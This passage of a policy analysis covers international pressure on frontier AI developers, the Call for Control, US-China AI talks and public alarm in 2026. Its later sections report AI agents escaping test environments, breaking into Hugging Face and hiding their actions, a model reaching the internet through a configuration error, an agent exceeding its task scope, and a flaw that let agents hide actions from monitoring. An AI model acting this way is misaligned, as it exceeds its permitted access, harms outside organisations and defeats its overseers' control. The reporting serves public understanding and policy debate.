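European officials and campaigners disagree about whether existing law is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act could deal with the risks from rogue AI systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments have not used their powers firmly enough. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, but prison terms for executives or fines in the billions would soon end reckless behaviour.

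Punishing American companies would also risk retaliation from the United States. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology firms. The EU would be vulnerable to such limits because the US government controls exports of many of the chips that Europe needs for its own AI.

### Money, energy and standing

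Foreign investors have some influence over companies that need to raise money. An Abu Dhabi state fund, MGX, has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. In 1902, bankers' refusal to lend helped end the naval race between Argentina and Chile, but those governments had few other places to borrow. American AI companies can raise money from investors at home, the largest technology firms can spend their own profits, and Chinese developers can seek funding from their state.

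Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, with large holdings in American technology companies. If it sold those shares, other investors would buy them, and the companies would lose no cash. The fund would do better to keep the shares and vote for stricter safety rules, though a stake of about 1.5 per cent rarely decides a vote.

Energy gives other governments even less leverage. Gulf states can refuse to host new data centres, but the United States and China can build them at home, though more slowly or at greater expense. War nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and interrupted Gulf oil and gas exports to everyone, but companies kept developing frontier models.

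Other governments can offer diplomatic recognition without giving up much. China wants them to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025, and they could ask for Chinese commitments on safety before joining. They could also give an American president public credit for an agreement. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global AI agreement while his country holds the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The prospect of an unfriendly reception in Asia may have helped end the French nuclear tests early, but prestige alone is unlikely to outweigh a technology that leaders expect to decide the balance of power.

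| Lever | Main holders | Time to take effect | Likely substitute | Cost to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines and materials | Netherlands, Germany, Japan | Years for machines, months for materials | Existing machines, stocks, other suppliers | Lost exports, retaliation |
| Processors and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Months | American factories, weaker Chinese chips | Damage to a main industry, risk to American protection |
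| Market access | EU and other large economies | Weeks for a product on sale | Other markets, use inside the company | Loss of useful AI, tariffs |
| Capital | Gulf states, Japan, Norway | Weeks for a company raising money | Profits, domestic investors, the Chinese state | Lost returns |
| Energy and sites | Gulf states, Nordic countries | Years for planned data centres | Sites at home | Lost investment |
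| Recognition | Any government, especially a summit host | Immediate | Praise from friendlier governments | Little |

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal during the opening of the UN General Assembly. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

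- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

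Støre compared the proposed AI oversight body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests that much would depend on consent, as it did with South Africa and India. Still, agreed thresholds would give outsiders a limit whose breach everyone would recognise, which they now lack.

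Twenty-two people signed the statement at its launch, representing the European Commission and twenty countries: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Other leaders could still sign later. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the next day, perhaps only because both Finland's president and its prime minister had signed.

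The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, and South Korea and Taiwan were not on the launch list. The countries that make ASML's machines and their mirrors therefore supported the Call, but those that make most of the world's AI processors, memory and chip chemicals did not.

The signatories of the statement on frontier AI made no threats, and a builder that ignores it loses nothing they supply. They did not explicitly ask for a slowdown either, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the statement is not binding, creates no agency or compulsory testing, and does not define its thresholds.

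The Call is closer to the protests of 1935 than to the American pressure on South Korea, but it asks for a smaller sacrifice. Hitler would have had to give up his army, whereas an AI company can submit to testing and keep its models. The signatories may also have gained more support by leaving out penalties. If they later agree on a threshold, they could announce in advance what they will withhold from anyone who crosses it. Miller's work on nuclear sanctions suggests that such a threat is most likely to work before its target has committed to building.

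A smaller group obtained more specific promises in November. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands joined ten AI companies in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

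### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two leading powers, the United States and China, have preferred to deal with each other. Their officials met on 20 September and promised more talks on AI safety. On 25 September, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". (Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) China's statement the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both countries committed to talk, but neither promised to slow its development of AI.

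An incident channel can still reduce the risk of a pre-emptive war. If an AI system that has escaped its developers attacks a Chinese network, for example, American officials could use the channel to explain that they did not order the attack. That explanation would not address the longer-term fears behind a preventive war.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments wrote in their accounts of a summit that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent described a much broader commitment, but without a text nobody can tell what counts as a military decision or as being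 involved in one. Even a written version would only limit how the two armies use AI and would leave them free to keep developing it.

At the UN in September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he also called for care because it had "some bad elements".

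He seems to object to foreign control more than to testing. On 29 September he published a voluntary accord with six American companies. They agreed to monitor their models, have outsiders assess their safety practices and report to an independent committee of the board, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The accord even acknowledges that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. These steps overlap with the first request in the Call for Control. Other governments may therefore get further by asking Washington to recognise a common test than to obey a new institution.

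### Plans for the middle powers

In 2025 Amadori and colleagues proposed an agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence. Acting together would give these countries more leverage than any would have individually, because each has little to withhold alone and a builder can replace one supplier more easily than ten. The members would also accept the limit they ask of others, so a builder could not complain of unequal treatment the way South Korea did over Japan's reprocessing plant. But it might reply that countries with no chance of winning the race give up very little by leaving it.

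The cost of joining is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a country would gain 10 if the race slowed and lose 2 by withholding its exports. Joining is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a slowdown by more than 20 percentage points. Few countries could expect that much influence, so most would prefer to let others bear the cost. If a builder offers the country investment worth 3 to stay out, joining has to raise the chance by more than 50 points. The coalition could make staying out less attractive by restricting trade with countries that do so, or by promising to act only once enough suppliers have joined.

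The demand to give up the race is also the hardest to enforce. Other governments would have to compel states to stop without an agreed threshold, and keep up the pressure for as long as anyone could resume the work. Companies may be willing to test a model before sale to keep their customers. But governments that believe the winner will dominate the world will accept a long embargo rather than give up the race, unless they are confident that their rival will give it up too.

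A memo from Uppsala University (2026) describes a choice facing mid-sized economies. They can adopt foreign AI and risk having its owners restrict the service, hold back the best systems or steal their data, or they can limit their use of it and risk falling behind economically and militarily. The memo proposes that these "bridge powers" instead pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models together.

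A shared model would give these countries a fallback, so they could press the leading powers with less fear of being cut off. But it would take years to build, would need the same chips, and would add another competitor to the race. The leading powers might speed up in response. A partnership that wanted to slow the race could instead stay behind the frontier and aim for models good enough for its own economies. That would give it much of the same independence while threatening the leading powers less.

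### Who depends on whom

Many of the countries that could apply pressure rely on the United States for their defence, computing power or both. This reliance can affect even safety testing. The Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October, according to CNA.

The countries in the supply chain are also drawing closer to the United States. On 15 November, the United States signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign a week later. The signatories want to protect the technology, energy and transport that advanced AI needs.

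Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have signed both this declaration and the Call for Control. The two are compatible, since a country can want both a reliable supply of chips and safer models. But a government that has just promised to make the supply chain more secure will find it awkward to threaten to interrupt that supply. The declaration also calls for diversifying suppliers to reduce excessive dependence, which would leave each supplier with less to withhold.

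The United States also depends on its partners. It wants their chips, memory and machines enough that it sought the declaration, just as it needed Pakistan in the 1980s and the Gulf states' bases in 2026. That gives its partners a chance to be heard on narrow requests, such as access for evaluators or shared incident reports. They would risk much more by demanding that Washington halt its leading projects.

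### Slowing one side and helping the other

Suppose outsiders slowed the United States but not China. If the United States started a year ahead and the pressure halved its speed, China would catch up after two years. Whether that would make the race safer depends on what the two governments believe.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, outside pressure that erases the leader's advantage can help or hinder a pause, depending on how bad the two governments think losing control of the AI would be. If both think it would be five times as bad as a safe victory would be good, both pause in a lopsided race, where one side has an 88 per cent chance of winning, even without trusting each other. In a level race they pause only if they trust each other, so levelling the race would make a pause harder to reach. If they think loss of control would be only three times as bad, the leader in the lopsided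 race pauses but the follower does not. Levelling the race could then help, provided that the two trust each other enough.

Like one-sided protest, one-sided pressure can give the state it slows a motive for preventive war. Existing chip controls carry this risk because they slow only China. If Chinese leaders conclude they cannot catch up, they have more reason to consider sabotage or a strike before an American lead becomes decisive.

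Outsiders can avoid some of this by applying the same conditions to both the United States and China. The EU can require the same tests for American and Chinese models, even if American companies have more European income at stake. South Korean memory-chip makers could require both countries to account for how they use the largest shipments, though Washington already restricts what these companies may sell to China. Outsiders could also offer inspectors to check any limit the two powers agreed on, since neither is likely to accept the other's word. Singapore or the United Arab Emirates might volunteer, but they would first have to convince Beijing that they were neutral, because both have joined the American supply-chain declaration.

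## Whether public alarm can slow AI developers

American AI companies need customers, investors and employees, and the politicians who could regulate them need votes. In 2026 many of these people became alarmed about AI, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, twice halted part of its training. Each halt also followed a security failure or a worrying test inside the company, so the alarm may not have caused either halt.

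### A year of warnings

| Date | Warnings and political responses | Pauses and delays, with the company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | – |
| July 2026 | Employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | – |
| August | – | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, citing an attack by its own AI agents and a new model's hacking ability |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier" | – |
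| 20 September | – | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days after one reached the internet |
| 23 September | Company heads address the UN Security Council | – |
| Late September | White House accord | OpenAI shelves its next Astra model, which did not stay within its tasks |
| 22 November | Alexandr Wang's essay, then new calls in Congress for a ban | – |

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The statement had no visible effect on the leading developers. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*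 (2026).

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a closed test at OpenAI. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and hid what they were doing. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks this attack helped change public opinion. He also credits Anthropic's report that people had tried to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons, and the growing number of warnings from scientists.

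Employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" the same month. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that by mid-September more than 1,300 computer scientists had called on the industry to slow down and the government to step in. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post with over 172 million views that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

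Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay calling for a global slowdown. He wanted to "pace" development rather than stop it. Martin explains that many people in the industry expect someone to build any technology that can be built, so they hope only to gain time for safeguards. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

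On 23 September Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said they were right. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

### Why OpenAI stopped training

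In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI explained its August pause by citing the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Those rules had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

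OpenAI's pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, on models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also held back its largest planned training run while it did smaller tests. Many other research jobs involving Astra stayed on hold until they met tougher security standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

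OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, although its own post named the attack as one of two reasons for urgency. It did not mention public opinion. Fortune noticed that OpenAI's term "pacing" was the word campaigners had used in their public letter. OpenAI's own rules required the pause, but OpenAI described it in language its critics had made popular. Public pressure seems to have made the pause easier, and perhaps more attractive, to announce, but does not seem to have caused it.

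The September pause is somewhat stronger evidence that public pressure can slow developers. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI contained it. This was a much smaller failure than the break-in at Hugging Face, yet OpenAI paused training of all its most capable models. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay had come between the two incidents, and Altman had just promised the public more caution. A good alternative explanation is that OpenAI had spent August hardening its research environments, and a second escape suggested that this had not worked.

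The public had no say in when OpenAI ended its pause in AI training. OpenAI based that decision on its engineers' tests. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had used teams of agents to look for ways out of its systems, repaired the flaws they found and cut off internet access. It told the public on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

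OpenAI also had an internal reason for not releasing its next Astra model. The company said the new agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic had paused some of its work earlier. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month before, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

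None of these companies claimed to be slowing the race as a whole. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, about 7 per cent of a year, and the August one covered only part of its training. The company paused because of incidents and failed tests, though public alarm may have made the second pause broader.

### Evaluators in place of a slowdown

Public alarm had a clearer effect on oversight. In his essay, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee-like access." No single incident required them to do this, and both made their promises when public concern was highest.

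Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms:

- Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.
- Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.
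- Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations. A team of six will spend four months at the company checking whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests.

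This is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement does not meet the September pledge.

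A dispute over firings has made the promise look even weaker. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

CNA observes that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to make AI safe without slowing its development. Outside evaluation therefore resembles the 1963 test ban, which answered public concern but let the nuclear powers continue their build-up by testing underground.

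An example with invented numbers shows why a company might admit evaluators. Suppose public anger costs the company 10. Pausing ends the anger but costs 30 in lost business if the company pauses alone, or 5 if its rivals pause too. Admitting evaluators costs 1 and halves the anger, for a total cost of 6. Acting alone, the company does best to admit evaluators. It would still slightly prefer a joint pause, so it may sincerely call for one while continuing to train. But if admitting evaluators reduces the anger to a fifth, the total cost falls to 3, and the company no longer has a reason to want a joint pause.

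Unlike underground tests, evaluators can uncover new reasons for alarm, which helps the campaigners. In October METR and another group, Redwood Research, reported a flaw that agents at OpenAI could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

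How much evaluators achieve also depends on what companies do with their findings. The terms announced so far cover access and publication, but not the power to stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

### Washington talks about a law

President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" in September, but later that month he published the White House accord, his voluntary agreement with six AI companies. Public alarm probably explains part of this change, though Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing". The accord has had some practical use, since OpenAI presents its new assessments as part of its commitments under it, though it also lets the company point to a weaker promise than Altman's.

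Members of Congress made many proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place. Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a narrower bill that would make developers test their models with government experts, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz hoped to advance it with her. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass any of them before the elections.

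It had passed none by 22 November, when Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, published "Superintelligence is Arriving". *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improved itself without limits. Wang was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. Nobody had yet verified the proof.

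Within hours, Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari quoted the warnings to demand a pause and a ban, Common Dreams reports. Democrats will control both chambers in January, which improves the chances of a vote. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Officials already have other powers. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The federal government can also act quickly. According to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June, longer than either of OpenAI's pauses in training.

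### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans favoured caution well before the attack on Hugging Face. In the spring of 2025 Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. Eighty per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. That autumn the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 adults. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was provably safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation.

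The wording of both polls probably increased the support they recorded. The choice Gallup offered did not mention falling behind China, the objection politicians raise most often. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban, and its 64 per cent figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe with people who never want it.

Still, majorities this large mean that campaigners already had enough public agreement in 2025, but too few people cared enough to act on it. A voter can want slower AI but choose a candidate because of fuel prices, as many Americans probably did in November 2026. Coxon's post and the Hugging Face attack may have mattered more by making an existing opinion urgent than by changing minds.

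### Why the sceptics expect the alarm to fade

Nuclear protest worked best when people could see the harm, someone could punish the government for it, campaigners had a narrow demand, and the government had a substitute it could accept. Sceptics doubt that a campaign to slow AI can meet these conditions.

Martin thinks each AI company sees itself in a prisoner's dilemma and will not slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale, so alarm has had some financial effect. But AI shares fell after the company heads called for a slowdown, which means investors reacted badly to the prospect of caution. Martin adds that AI investment may reach 2.5 per cent of American national income next year, so a real slowdown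 would hurt the wider economy and the politicians who imposed it.

Some sceptics also distrust the people raising the alarm. The editors of *National Review*, quoted in The Week, suspect that leading companies want regulation that would protect their position. That suspicion is a reason to examine the details of any law the companies support, but it does not explain why Coxon raised the alarm, since he gave up his job.

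The demands are often vague. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang had asked the industry to act differently without saying that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it slow down. "Pace the frontier" has the same weakness, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company is developing AI more slowly than it otherwise would. Even a ban on superintelligence would need a definition, and governments have not agreed on one. Compliance with METR's requests is much easier to check. It has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose the limits on evaluators' access. Campaigners could go further and demand that no company train a frontier model unless outsiders can read its monitoring records.

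The campaigners' best answer to the sceptics is that AI has begun to harm people who have no part in the race to develop it. Early warnings about superintelligence concerned something nobody had seen, but by October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company can dismiss a forecast more easily than a break-in, and OpenAI's pauses came only after its agents had caused real trouble.

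So far, however, these incidents have created less pressure than fallout did. The known victims are mostly organisations rather than children, and much of the evidence is in company records, whereas any competent laboratory could measure strontium in milk. A developer can also respond to an incident with a repair, as OpenAI did when it fixed its systems in 11 days and carried on. Repairs will satisfy the public only if they keep working, and the September escape came about a month after OpenAI announced improved safeguards.

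Campaigners have a harder task in China, because its citizens cannot vote out their government and have little room to protest. Public alarm might therefore slow only American companies. Scientists might influence the Chinese government, as Velikhov and his colleagues influenced the Soviet government in the 1980s. An escape by a Chinese company's own AI agents might persuade Chinese officials faster, since they would notice an attack on their own networks without a public campaign.
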